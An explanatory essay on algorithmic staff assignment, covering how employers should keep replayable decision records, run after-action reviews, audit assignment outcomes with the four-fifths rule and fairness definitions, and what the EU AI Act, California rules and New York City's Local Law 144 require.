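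Exceptions also create problems. A firm that excuses illness has to decide whether to ask for proof, which means collecting medical information, and someone has to judge the doubtful cases. If a supervisor judges them informally, friends may be excused more often than others. A sensible system would list the reasons the law protects, remove the penalty automatically when a rider gives one, and check a sample afterwards. Some riders would cheat, but a few false excuses are probably a smaller problem than penalising everyone who strikes or falls ill.

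### Writing the rules with the people they affect

Berg and Johnston offer a simple way to find such faults before a system goes live. They examine the objectives, data and programming of AI systems used in personnel management. They review existing research and are sceptical of the whole field, arguing that many personnel tasks have aims that no one can reduce to numbers.

Deliveroo's system had problems with its objective, its data and its programming. The objective was presumably to have enough riders on the road, but the system rewarded a clean attendance record. The data showed that a rider was absent but not why, and the programming gave riders a later booking time for every absence. Collecting more of the same absence data would not have helped.

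Scheduling should be easier than hiring by this standard, because hours, skills and locations are fairly easy to record. Berg and Johnston warn that it still fails when designers overlook part of how the work gets done, and they point out that designers tend to forget the workers. During the pandemic, Massachusetts used an algorithm to send nursing staff to short-staffed care homes based on urgency, location and the workers' availability. The published account reported more staff per resident and credited close collaboration between the care homes, policy-makers and designers, but did not mention what the nurses thought.

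Their best counterexample comes from BT, a British telecommunications company whose technicians travel to repair and maintain its network. Managers used to allocate the jobs. BT then built a system, with the technicians' help, that gives each qualified technician a list of suitable tasks in line with the company's productivity expectations. The technicians choose their tasks and locations from the list and keep some freedom to deal with problems the software's designers did not foresee.

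According to Berg and Johnston, who rely on a 2022 account by Wang and colleagues, productivity rose by 10% and absence for mental health reasons fell by more than a third. They describe no comparison group, so other changes at BT may explain part of this. BT also involved the technicians in designing the system, gave them a choice of tasks and gave them better recommendations at the same time, so it is unclear from the figures which of these mattered most.

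BT's design suggests a different way to handle soft constraints. Qualifications are hard constraints that determine which tasks go on each technician's list. Technicians make their own trade-offs when they choose from the list, so nobody at head office has to decide how many points a shorter drive home is worth. This works best when there are plenty of tasks to choose from. If two technicians want the same job, or nobody wants the one at the far end of the county, BT still needs a rule or a manager to decide who does it.

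## Records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

When a technician asks in June why she was left without a post in January, her employer may no longer be able to tell her. It may have since corrected the personnel files, changed the weights and updated the software. A manager who approved 120 names in an hour is unlikely to remember a particular one.

An assignment record contains the inputs, rules, software version, output, alternatives, human action and reasons for one assignment. It is complete if someone who had no part in the decision can run the software again, get the same plan and see what the manager did with it.

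A system log is a list of events that software records automatically, such as when a search started and when a user clicked "approve". Engineers use it to find faults, but it contains much less than someone would need to reconstruct a decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own), finds that such logs can be technically complete and still be little help in a dispute. For example, a log may show that a program sent a message but not whose request authorised it.

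An explanation is meant for a particular listener. "You did not get P1 because your file lists no certificate" is a good explanation for technician B, but nobody can check it without the record. A justification written afterwards defends the decision, and its writer already knows about the complaint and perhaps how the posting turned out. Even an honest manager who writes in June about a choice she made in January may not know whether she saw the certificate entry at the time or has only heard about it since. If she adds a reason later, she should give it its own date and leave the original entry unchanged.

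### What the record contains

The table lists the fields for the plan that left B without a post.

| Field | In the example | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data as they stood | Twelve scores and four certificate entries on the day of the run | Whether the file or the software was at fault |
| Rules and weights in force | P1 requires a certificate | Whether somebody had changed a rule |
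| Software version and settings | The solver's version and how it breaks ties | Whether a new result comes from a correction or an update |
| Output | A in P1, C in P2, D in P3, total 21 | Whether anyone altered the plan later |
| Rejected alternatives | Three plans worth 20 | How close B came to a post |
| What the reviewer saw, and for how long | Names and a total, for thirty seconds a name | Whether she could have noticed the error |
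| Action and reason | Approved, no comment | Who settled the assignment, and why |
| Waivers | None | Who accepted a broken rule |
| Later outcome | How A, C and D did in their posts | Whether the scores predicted anything |

An employer can't store every rejected plan. Four technicians and three posts allow only 24 plans, but the number of ways to put 500 people in 500 posts has more than 1,100 digits. The employer needs to keep only the best few plans and, for each person left out, the best plan that would have included them. For B, that plan put A in P1, B in P2 and D in P3. It was worth 20, so B missed a post by one point even with the wrong certificate entry.

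The field for what the reviewer saw should contain a copy of the screen, or enough data to reconstruct it. The certificate entry was in the database the whole time, but that is not evidence that it appeared on the manager's screen.

Published lists of log fields tend to be shorter than this one. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes a program that looks for gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act. The program requires a log to include the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags, and it treats a missing link to the software version as a separate fault. These fields omit the alternatives and the reviewer's reason. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs also omit when authority passes from one party to another, what checks people carried out, and who owned the final decision. The paper proposes a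 format that would record these. It illustrates the format with an invented hiring process and one public case, but does not report a trial at an employer.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also lists useful evidence of oversight: a named reviewer, her authority, what triggers her to step in, whom she can turn to, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Many firms provide an organisation chart instead of this evidence.

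A basic log takes little work to set up. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) follows one company that installed an open-source logging tool for its language-model software in about 32 person-hours. Its developers could then trace what the software had done. But the tool recorded only which customer organisation had used the software, so the company could not identify who had checked a result. Recording individual users would have required changing how people log in, and might have conflicted with their privacy.

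### Replaying B's assignment

Suppose B complains, and the employer finds that B held the certificate all along but the file was wrong on the day of the run. A reviewer can replay the assignment to learn whether the error kept B from getting the post.

She should start by running the stored version of the software on the stored data without correcting anything. This should give the original plan, with A in P1, C in P2 and D in P3, for a total of 21. If it gives a different plan, something is missing from the record, and she couldn't rely on any later comparison.

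She then changes only B's certificate entry and runs the same version again. The total rises from 21 to 22, B goes to P1, A moves to P2 and C is left out, as in the original plan without the certificate rule. Since nothing else differs between the two runs, the wrong entry kept B out.

The replay would fail without the first field in the table, the data as they stood. Suppose the personnel office corrected B's entry as soon as B complained and kept no copy of the old file. Rerunning the software now gives a plan worth 22, but the plan that went out was worth 21, and the reviewer can't tell whether the file, the solver or a manual change caused the difference.

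A replay that seems to work but gives the wrong answer is more dangerous. Suppose the employer also updated its scores in the spring, and B's score in P1 fell from 8 to 6. On today's data, the plan with B in P1 is worth 6 + 8 + 6 = 20, and the plan without B is still worth 21. The reviewer would wrongly tell B that the certificate had made no difference.

For facts that change, the record needs two dates, one for when the fact became true and one for when the employer entered it. B's certificate might have been valid from 3 January but entered on 12 June. With only the January date, the file would appear to have been correct on the day of the run, and with only the June date, B would appear to have qualified too late.

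### When a language model supplied the scores

Storing the prompt and the model's name is not enough to reconstruct a decision made with a language model. Unlike a solver with fixed settings, which normally gives the same answer each time, a language model may answer the same prompt differently because its output is usually partly random. The vendor may also change or withdraw the model.

Suppose a language model scored the technicians from their files, as in Maritan's design, and a solver then made the plan. In 100 new runs, the model scores B 8 for P1 in 70 runs and 6 in the other 30, and its other scores don't change. With the certificate entry corrected, B gets P1 in the 70 runs and no post in the other 30. With the wrong entry, B gets no post in any run. The employer can say that the error deprived B of a roughly 70% chance of a post, with a sampling error of about nine percentage points.

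Storing the scores from the original run would allow a fuller answer. If the model gave B an 8, the reviewer can feed that score to the solver and find that B would have had P1. This works only if the wrong entry did not affect the scores. If the model's input included "no certificate", it may have given B a lower score for P1. The reviewer then has to run the model repeatedly on the corrected file and report how often B gets a post.

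An employer should store whatever the model passes to the next step, whether scores, a list of constraints or code for a solver, so that the later steps can be rerun exactly. Asking the model months later why it gave a particular score can't replace this record, because the model normally has no memory of the earlier run. Its answer may be fluent, but it is a justification written afterwards.

### The after-action review

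A replay shows which entry caused the error, but not why that entry was wrong or how to prevent the next error. Armies address such questions with a well-tried method, the after-action review, in which the people involved discuss what they intended, what happened, why, and what to change.

*Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) traces the US Army's after action review partly to interviews held during the Second World War. The military historian S. L. A. Marshall found that he could not reconstruct the order of events in a battle from official documents, so he began gathering soldiers straight after the fighting and interviewing them as a group. He and his colleagues held more than 2,000 such interviews in Europe alone.

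The other practice was a bad example. After training exercises, umpires judged who had won, partly from factors such as the size of the attacking force and how much noise it made. The senior umpire then lectured the soldiers on their errors. The soldiers often resented these lectures and did not believe them.

Better records helped to change this. In a training method that the Army introduced in 1973, each soldier had a number on his helmet and a telescope on his rifle. To claim a hit, he read an opponent's number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. This provided fairly good evidence of who had shot whom, and soldiers in early trials met unprompted to discuss it. The first formal after-action reviews followed in the mid-1970s.

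In the Army's version, a trainer from outside the unit asks open questions, and the soldiers work out for themselves what happened, why, and how to improve. This takes a platoon 30 to 45 minutes. The Army updated its doctrine with a training circular in February 2025. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) lists the follow-up the Army expects, such as retraining, revised procedures and shared lessons.

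The evidence that these reviews improve performance is good, though little of it comes from ordinary work. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found an average gain of 0.67 standard deviations over comparison conditions. They call this an improvement of about 25%, which appears to mean that an average performer would move from the 50th to the 75th percentile, not that output would rise by 25%. Without three unusually large results, the gain was 0.54. Only six samples came from real work rather than simulations, and their average gain was 0.56. Many of the studies did not assign people at random.

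Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, put the gain from these reviews at 0.79 across 61 studies. Their measure is broader than performance alone and includes attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies. Keiser and Arthur also found that reviews work better with objective records of the event, such as a video. This somewhat supports keeping assignment records, but the studies were about how people carry out tasks, and a manager who assigns people gets slower and poorer feedback than a soldier in an exercise.

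The review of B's case would begin with what the employer intended, which was to put qualified people in all three posts and get the best total it could. The record and the replay show that the solver treated B as unqualified and that the manager approved the plan from a screen that did not mention certificates. The causes might be that the personnel office enters renewals once a quarter and that nobody checks on people left without a post. The employer could then adopt the two checks suggested earlier, one with the body that issues certificates and one on everyone left out. Someone should also be responsible for checking, after the next run, whether both changes were made.

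The personnel clerk who enters renewals and a technician should both attend, because the manager may not know about the quarterly delay. Someone other than the manager should lead. The employer should also review a few assignments that drew no complaint, since B's error was discovered only because B spoke up.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli count a session as a debrief only if its main purpose is learning rather than punishment. They cite research that people become defensive and share less when they expect their answers to count against them. This creates a problem for an employer that also wants to hold someone responsible for the mistake. A sensible compromise is to let any disciplinary inquiry use the assignment record but not what people said in the review. The clerk can then admit to the quarterly delay without giving evidence against herself, and the entry dates remain available to anyone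 who needs them.

### The results nobody sees

Even with a perfect record, the employer knows how A did in P1 but not how B would have done, because A worked there. Better software can't supply that missing outcome, which is also missing for the officers whom AutoCSL left out. The replay's total of 22 is a sum of predicted scores, so it shows what the system would have recommended, not that the work would have gone better.

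In the example there are twelve possible pairings of a technician and a post, and the employer sees how only three turn out. With 500 people and 500 posts, it sees 500 of 250,000, or 0.2%. The observed pairings are also not a fair sample, because the system picked them for their high scores. If P1 is an easy post where anyone would do well, the outcomes will make even worthless scores look good.

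Calkins and colleagues recommend that the US Air Force collect officers' satisfaction with their posts and each unit's satisfaction with the officer it received. Both would be worth collecting, because without them the service can't tell whether its recommendations work even for the officers it places. But neither would show how another officer would have done in the same post, because a unit can rate only the officer it received.

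An employer can close a little of the gap by drawing lots when two plans have the same total score, recording that it did so, and comparing the results after many such draws. Because chance decided who went where, a difference between the groups can't come from how the system chose them. This seems fair when the scores are equal and the posts are similar, but it would be hard to defend if one of the posts were in another city. The employer also learns nothing about people with low scores, because they never take part in the draw.

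The gap is also a reason not to judge a decision by its result. If A does well in P1, the employer cannot tell from that what B lost, so it should not treat the wrong certificate entry as harmless.

### What the law requires employers to keep

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow for automatic recording of events over their whole lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes, to the vendor's monitoring of its product, and to the employer's monitoring of how the system operates. These purposes do not include reconstructing one person's assignment. The article lists minimum contents for the logs, including the identity of the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act uses the word "traceability"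 once and never defines it.

An employer could therefore satisfy Article 12 with a log that no one could use to replay B's case. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that Article 14, on human oversight, is the stronger reason to keep more records, because a bare log can't show that effective oversight was possible. European standards bodies are writing a standard on logging, and the public could comment on a draft until 20 August 2026. The final version may be more specific than the Act.

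Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). Article 26 sets the same minimum for the employer. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. If the software runs on the vendor's computers, the employer may control none of the logs, so its contract should specify who keeps them. The European Commission's *Article 26*, as worded before the July 2026 amendments, also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. For employment systems, all these duties start in December 2027, as noted earlier.

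Six months is a short time to keep logs of assignment decisions. If an employer fills posts once a year, a worker may discover an error only when the next round opens, after the logs have been deleted. The employer would find it hard to argue that six months suits the purpose of such a system. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act still allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers, so a union could negotiate a longer period.

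California requires employers to keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The rule comes from the state's Civil Rights Council and took effect on 1 October 2025. The period used to be two years, according to Mondaq's *California's new AI and automated decision rules*.

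The California rule also covers technology that only helps a person to decide, according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025), so careful human review does not exempt the software. Reed Smith's *California Civil Rights Council makes final revisions to regulations*, which discusses the proposed text, includes selection criteria among the records to keep. For an assignment system, those would probably include the rules and weights. But a duty to keep data does not require an employer to create the records needed to replay a decision, so an employer that never recorded its solver's version has no record of it to keep.

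The AI Act's duties don't cover purely military systems. A military service that sends people on three-year tours should still keep its records for more than three years if it wants to compare its scores with how the tours went.

### Clicks, boilerplate and surveillance

Logs are better evidence against a claim of careful review than for one, because they record what a reviewer did on a computer, not what she thought. If she had a page open for four minutes, she may have studied it or answered the phone. But if she approved a 60-page file after eight seconds, nobody can credibly claim that she read it.

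Written reasons show more of what someone was thinking, but people who must give hundreds of them soon reuse a stock phrase, such as "Best fit for the needs of the team", that could describe any candidate. Asking for a specific fact, as suggested earlier, helps because somebody else can check a statement like "B renewed the certificate on 3 January". A reviewer can test a reason by applying it to a different candidate. If it fits that person equally well, it doesn't explain why the first was chosen. Managers may also let a language model draft their reasons, so the record should state who or what wrote the text.

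The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. A log of how long a manager spends on each name could help her by showing that she has too little time, but her employer could also use it to rank managers by speed. Managers would then learn to hurry or to leave pages open, depending on which looks better. Workers are also at risk if software builds profiles from their reasons for refusing tasks, as Maritan's does. A single mention of a bad back could affect a technician's later assignments.

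*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends limiting what the records are used for, who can open them and how long they are kept, rather than keeping everything. It also recommends a way to extract the minimum evidence needed for a dispute. For reviewers, the most important limit is probably a written promise not to use the timings for pay or discipline except in an inquiry into a particular assignment. Managers will not believe this promise unless someone outside their chain of command can check that it is kept.

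Long retention also conflicts with data minimisation, the principle in European privacy law that an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs. Datenschutz-Notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a baseline for deciding how long to keep logs, so the employer has to justify keeping them longer. The conflict is greater in assignment than in hiring, because reconstructing the decision about B also requires the scores of A, C and D. If the employer deletes A's data when A leaves the firm, it can no longer show B how the decision was made.

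The employer can avoid much of this conflict by separating what the solver used from everything else. The solver needs scores, eligibility and penalties, but not names. The totals are still 21 and 22 if the technicians are numbered 1 to 4. If A asked to stay near a child's school, the record can show the penalty and that someone accepted the request, while the employer can store the school's letter elsewhere or destroy it. Codes offer weak protection in a team of four, where everyone can guess who number 2 is, but they work better for 500 people if the list linking codes to names has a separate owner.

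However, crudely removing personal details can damage the record. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that strips sensitive information from its records before storing them. If such a filter treated B's certificate entry as sensitive, it would delete the one fact that decided the case.

### Protecting the record

A record is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can change it. The usual protection is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character in the file changes the hash. Traccia calculates a hash for each input and output. If the manager rewrote her reason after B complained, the new text would no longer match the original hash.

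Someone with full control of the system could rewrite the reason and recalculate the code. To guard against this, each record's code can include the previous record's code, so that changing one entry means changing all the later ones. The employer can also send the latest code each week to a union or an outside auditor, so that anyone can compare that copy with the code in the employer's records. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends tamper-evident records of this general kind for every significant action by an AI agent, and a named person accountable for each agent.

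A record can be preserved this way and still be false. A hash would have preserved B's wrong certificate entry, along with the evidence that it was wrong on the day of the run. Corrections should therefore be added as new entries and never replace old ones.

Each person's access to the records should depend on what they have to do. The manager can read her own entries and add a dated comment but not edit them. An engineer tracing a fault needs the version and settings, but rarely any names. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, public authorities can demand the logs a vendor controls if they give reasons. B's right to see the record is a separate and harder matter, partly because the record also contains three colleagues' scores. The employer should also log who opens the records, since a supervisor who looks up the same technician's refusals every week may be using them for something other than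 a dispute.

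## Auditing an assignment system

Replaying technician B's case can show that a wrong certificate entry kept B from getting a post. Finding out whether such errors happen more often to night staff than to day staff, or to women than to men, requires an audit of the system that compares many assignments.

An audit is an examination of a system or its decisions against stated criteria by someone who did not make those decisions. Employers sometimes also use the word for monitoring, internal testing and after-action reviews, which are looser activities. In monitoring, an employer continuously tracks its own figures, such as the monthly count of overrides, and needs neither an outsider nor a criterion. In internal testing, developers run tests of their own choosing on their own product. An after-action review is meant for learning and has no pass or fail result.

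The employer and the auditor need to agree on the criteria before the audit starts, because an auditor who can pick them after seeing the figures will nearly always find one that the system meets. "The software should be fair" is too vague to test. A usable criterion is "Nobody is left without a post because of an error in their file", which the plan that left out B fails.

### Three objects of audit

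An auditor can examine the model, the process around it, or the pattern of assignments that comes out.

The model includes any program that scores people, the solver and the solver's rules. An auditor studies the inputs, the training data and the weights, runs cases with known answers, and changes one detail at a time, for example by giving two otherwise identical files different pronouns. A pass applies only to the version and data that the auditor tested. A person's file may still be wrong, a later update may behave differently, and managers may use the scores in ways the designers didn't intend.

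The process includes everyone who prepares the data, reviews the output or grants exceptions. An auditor checks how long managers have to review each person, what their screens show, who can correct a file, and how many planted errors the managers catch. The audit should also cover any automatic summaries. US defence policy has explicitly let promotion boards consider "automated computer summaries" of officers' records since 2013, according to IDA, a research institute that works for the Defense Department. A good process can still produce a skewed result, since even careful managers rarely notice a bias that is spread over many decisions. Managers may also review more carefully when they know an auditor is present.

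To audit the pattern, an auditor counts who gets the sought-after posts, who gets the unpopular ones and who gets nothing, and compares groups, sites and years. This requires no access to the software. An auditor could have caught AutoCSL's error with intelligence officers' reports this way. But balanced totals don't mean each assignment was correct, and B could be wrongly left out in a year when every group did equally well. Two faults can also cancel out. If the software favours men and one manager usually overrides it in favour of women, the totals will look even until that manager retires.

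Some auditors try to cover the whole chain in an end-to-end audit, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) does for a public employment agency. An employer that can afford only one kind of audit should probably start with the pattern, which is the cheapest to examine and helps the auditor decide where to look next.

### The four-fifths rule

Suppose software recommends 40 of 100 eligible men and 6 of 20 eligible women for a sought-after post abroad. The men's selection rate is 0.40 and the women's is 0.30, so the ratio of the rates is

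0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

*Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense* (Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues, 2023) notes that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has long advocated a "four-fifths rule" for spotting practices that disadvantage a group. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 0.8 times that of the group with the highest rate. The software in the example falls short of that. If it recommended one more woman, the women's rate would be 0.35 and the ratio would be 0.875, which is above the threshold. If there were only 46 places, so that she replaced a man, the ratio would be 0.35 / 0.39, or about 0.90.

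A single recommendation can therefore turn a failure into a pass. Even a lottery for the 46 places among the 120 people would fail the rule about 28% of the time, by giving places to six or fewer women. An army that applied the rule to 20 units of this size would expect five or six failures even if no unit was biased. With ten times as many people and places, the lottery would fail only about 2% of the time.

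Small numbers can also hide a real bias. If each woman has a 30% chance of selection and the men's rate stays at 40%, seven or more of the 20 women will be selected about 39% of the time, and the system will pass. In a squadron with two women, their selection rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the ratio is close to useless.

With large groups, the test can be too lenient. If 4,000 of 10,000 men and 700 of 2,000 women were selected, the ratio would again be 0.875, but chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 10,000 trials. An auditor should report the ratio, the number of people behind it and how often chance alone would produce such a gap.

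Adding units together makes the numbers larger, but the total can mislead. The same 40 men and 6 women might come from two bases:

| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Base X | 30 of 50 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Base Y | 10 of 50 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Both | 40 of 100 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Men and women at the same base have the same chance of getting the post. The overall gap arises because three-quarters of the women work at base Y, where few people of either sex get it. An auditor who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the system treats men and women at the same base differently, but looking only at each base would miss the gap. The auditor needs to find out why so many women are at Y, which may be the result of earlier assignments. Cabreros and colleagues describe a similar process in the armed forces, which mostly promote from within, so a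 disparity in the lower ranks leads to one in the higher ranks.

The ratio also depends on who counts as eligible. If only 80 of the men and 12 of the women wanted to go abroad, and the audit counts only them, half of each group got a recommendation and the ratio is 1. Counting only those people seems fairer, unless the software also influenced who wanted to go, as Project Compass may do with its emails to sailors.

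For a small unit, reading files is often better than calculating ratios. Fourteen women in the example got no recommendation, and at ten minutes a file, an auditor could read all of their files in under two and a half hours. The auditor would mix them with files from men who were also passed over and look for mistakes.

### Unwanted postings, workloads and teams

The four-fifths rule assumes that selection is good for the person selected. Suppose an employer sends 5 of 100 men and 4 of 20 women to a remote site that nobody likes. Women are four times as likely to be sent, but because their selection rate is the higher one, a careless auditor would report no problem for them. Comparing the shares who were spared doesn't reveal the problem either, since 95% of men and 80% of women were spared, and 0.80 / 0.95 is 0.84, which also passes. To detect the burden, the auditor has to compare the rates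 of being sent, 5% and 20%, and treat the higher rate as the worse one.

An audit of workload needs both the average for each group and the maximum for any one person. If every nurse on a ward is on the roster, every group has a selection rate of 100%, even when nurses in one group average six nights a month and those in another average four. Group averages can also be equal while one nurse works twelve nights. Hours alone may not be enough either, since a quiet night and a night with two emergencies count the same on a roster.

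Team assignments are even harder to audit, because the harm may come from how people are combined. Six women could be placed in pairs on three teams or as the only woman on each of six teams, and the selection rate would be the same. Depending on the work, an auditor might check how often someone is the only member of a demographic group on a team, who leads, and who repeatedly gets the tasks that don't lead to promotion. The employer has to decide which of these it cares about, because no auditor can test them all and some will look bad by chance.

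### Accurate, fair and explainable

RAND has gone further than most in setting out what an audit of a military personnel model should measure. *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management* (Snoke, Walsh and Williams, 2024), the fourth volume of its series for the US Air Force, defines a safe system as one that is accurate, fair and explainable. Snoke and colleagues argue that machine learning needs to be tested for these qualities because it does not follow well-understood rules that personnel experts have written in advance. They tried the framework on systems they built for two kinds of board, those that decide officers' promotions and those that decide who gets further professional education.

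A companion volume, *The Personnel Records Scoring System* (Schulker, Williams and colleagues, 2024), describes the scoring method. The researchers split the text of officers' performance reports into individual terms and recorded which terms each report contained. They then fitted models that used the terms to predict promotion to lieutenant colonel and colonel, and the scores education boards had given. The system can also give a board a summary highlighting the statements that most helped or hurt an officer.

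Accuracy here means agreement with past boards. Simple linear models, which add or subtract a fixed amount for each term, reached high accuracy and predicted about as well as deep learning, a far more complex method. This suggests that an employer need not give up accuracy to use a model people can inspect. The result may be partly due to the formulaic language of Air Force reports, and a company whose managers write freely might not get the same result. As with AutoCSL, agreement with past boards is a good standard only to the extent that the boards decided well.

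The linear models are also easy to explain, because an auditor can list the terms and see how much each one adds to a score. The terms that mattered most matched statements that expert raters recognised. That is reassuring, but the experts may recognise them because boards have always rewarded them. Wording can still be a proxy for career field, as it was in AutoCSL, so an auditor should compare scores across fields as well as read the list.

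The earlier report by Cabreros and colleagues explains the choices about fairness in most detail. It identifies three aims in the Defense Department's policies and matches each with a mathematical definition. Ignoring race and sex corresponds to fairness through unawareness, which means removing them from the inputs. Rewarding merit corresponds to true positive balance, which means the system picks the same share of the deserving candidates in each group. Building a force that reflects the country corresponds to statistical parity, or equal selection rates. These policies date from 2021 or earlier, and the department may no longer hold all three aims.

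The example of 40 men and 6 women can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a past board had judged the same 120 people:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 100 | 20 |
| Chosen by the board | 48 | 8 |
| Recommended by the software | 40 | 6 |
| Recommended, of those the board chose | 36 of 48 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Recommended, of those the board rejected | 4 of 52 (8%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |

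If the board's choices are a good measure of merit, the software has true positive balance, because it selected 75% of the deserving people in each group. It fails statistical parity, because it selected 40% of one group and 30% of the other. A vendor and a union could each accurately report one of these results.

Cabreros and colleagues write that a system generally can't satisfy both definitions at once, which seems slightly too strong. The software could recommend two more women whom the board had rejected, which would give both groups a selection rate of 40% and leave the 75% unchanged. But it would then recommend 17% of the women the board rejected and 8% of the men it rejected, so it would fail a third test, equal false positive rates. Its agreement with the board would also fall from 85% to 83%. The employer has to choose which kind of unfairness it is least willing to accept, and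 an auditor needs a written record of that choice.

True positive balance is also only as reliable as the earlier decisions. If past boards demanded more from women, the eight women they chose may be stronger than the 48 men, and several women they rejected may have deserved the post. Cabreros and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking earlier research for bias before using old decisions as a standard.

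Schulker and colleagues write in the first volume that the two board projects demonstrated that machine learning is feasible for these processes. Feasibility does not establish that the systems are safe to use, which would depend on limits that the Air Force has to set. RAND has since extended the scoring system to senior enlisted personnel and tested it with stricter measures of accuracy. *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers* (Hyde, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports higher accuracy, with the best models combining the text of reports with ordinary personnel data.

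Hyde and colleagues also suggest using the scores as "an objective benchmark" for comparing raters' actual decisions. A large difference between a rater and the model would be a good reason to reread the file. But "objective" is too strong, because the model learned from earlier boards' decisions, and a rater who departs from it may be correcting an old bias.

### Is software easier to audit than a person?

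Cabreros and colleagues conclude that the Defense Department should consider using machine learning to aid personnel decisions. They accept that algorithms can introduce bias, but they don't think leaving decisions to people alone is better, because an organisation can audit an algorithm and then constrain it to meet a chosen standard. When they published this in June 2023, they called their work preventive because they had found no machine learning in use for the department's personnel decisions. The Army began using AutoCSL that summer.

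The main argument for auditing software is that tests can be repeated. An auditor can give a model the same file a thousand times, changing only the officer's sex. A promotion board can't be tested this way because it would soon recognise the file, and its members change from year to year. The auditor can also test a proposed change to a model on last year's candidates before it affects anyone's career.

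Constraining a model means changing it so that a measured difference between groups shrinks. An engineer can alter the training data, change how the model learns, or adjust its predictions afterwards, often by setting a different cut-off for each group. With a board, an organization can only advise members that diversity matters, and Cabreros and colleagues observe that people may apply such advice inconsistently. But they also warn that separate cut-offs can look like open discrimination and that rules against quotas may forbid equal selection rates. Zhang et al. (2023) studied ways to reduce gaps between groups in hiring tests and concluded that machine learning might bring small improvements but was unlikely to resolve the problem.

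AI's auditing advantage over human decisions is smaller than it first appears, because an auditor can examine the pattern of assignments whoever made them. Cabreros and colleagues say that people's decisions "can be similarly audited". IDA did something close to this when it assessed whether military selection boards should see information that identifies race, ethnicity or gender. It analysed officers' promotion outcomes and interviewed people who had served on the boards. Interviews are a poor substitute for a thousand repeated tests, but an employer could also give several boards practice files with known differences and compare their choices.

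The tools that Cabreros and colleagues offer cover only the algorithm, but in most assignment systems people still act on its output. Suppose an engineer constrains the software so that it recommends 40 of the 100 men and 8 of the 20 women, a rate of 0.40 for each group. If a manager then turns down four men and four women, the rates fall to 0.36 and 0.20, a ratio of 0.56, but an audit of the software alone would still find equal rates. People can also improve on the software's recommendations, as the Danish recruiters did when they searched beyond its list.

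RAND's argument therefore holds for the part of a decision that the software makes, but it holds for the whole decision only if the employer records each stage of the assignment separately. An auditor can then compare who was eligible, who was recommended and who got the post. Without those records, adding software could make the human part harder to examine, because an employer could point to the model's good results when asked about the manager.

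### What New York City's audit law has achieved

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law requiring audits of this kind. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) quotes its main rule, which bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. Candidates must receive notice of the tool ten business days in advance, according to *Pramana* (2026). The law covers hiring and promotion, and the city has enforced it since July 2023.

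*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), citing a study by Groves and colleagues, reports that only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. That is a small number for a city of New York's size, but it doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. A firm with no published audit may use no such tool, may believe its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider checking its website can't tell which. The title of *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, fits this problem.

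The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has had similar trouble. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. One company could account for several instances, and "potential" means nobody had yet proved a violation. Even so, two sets of officials checking compliance with the same law should not get such different results.

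DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department struggled most when employers had not disclosed that they used AI or had not posted an audit. This is a serious weakness in a system that depends on complaints, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain about it.

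The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Enforcement may improve as a result. But the Comptroller examined how the city applied the law, so the review doesn't show whether hiring has become fairer.

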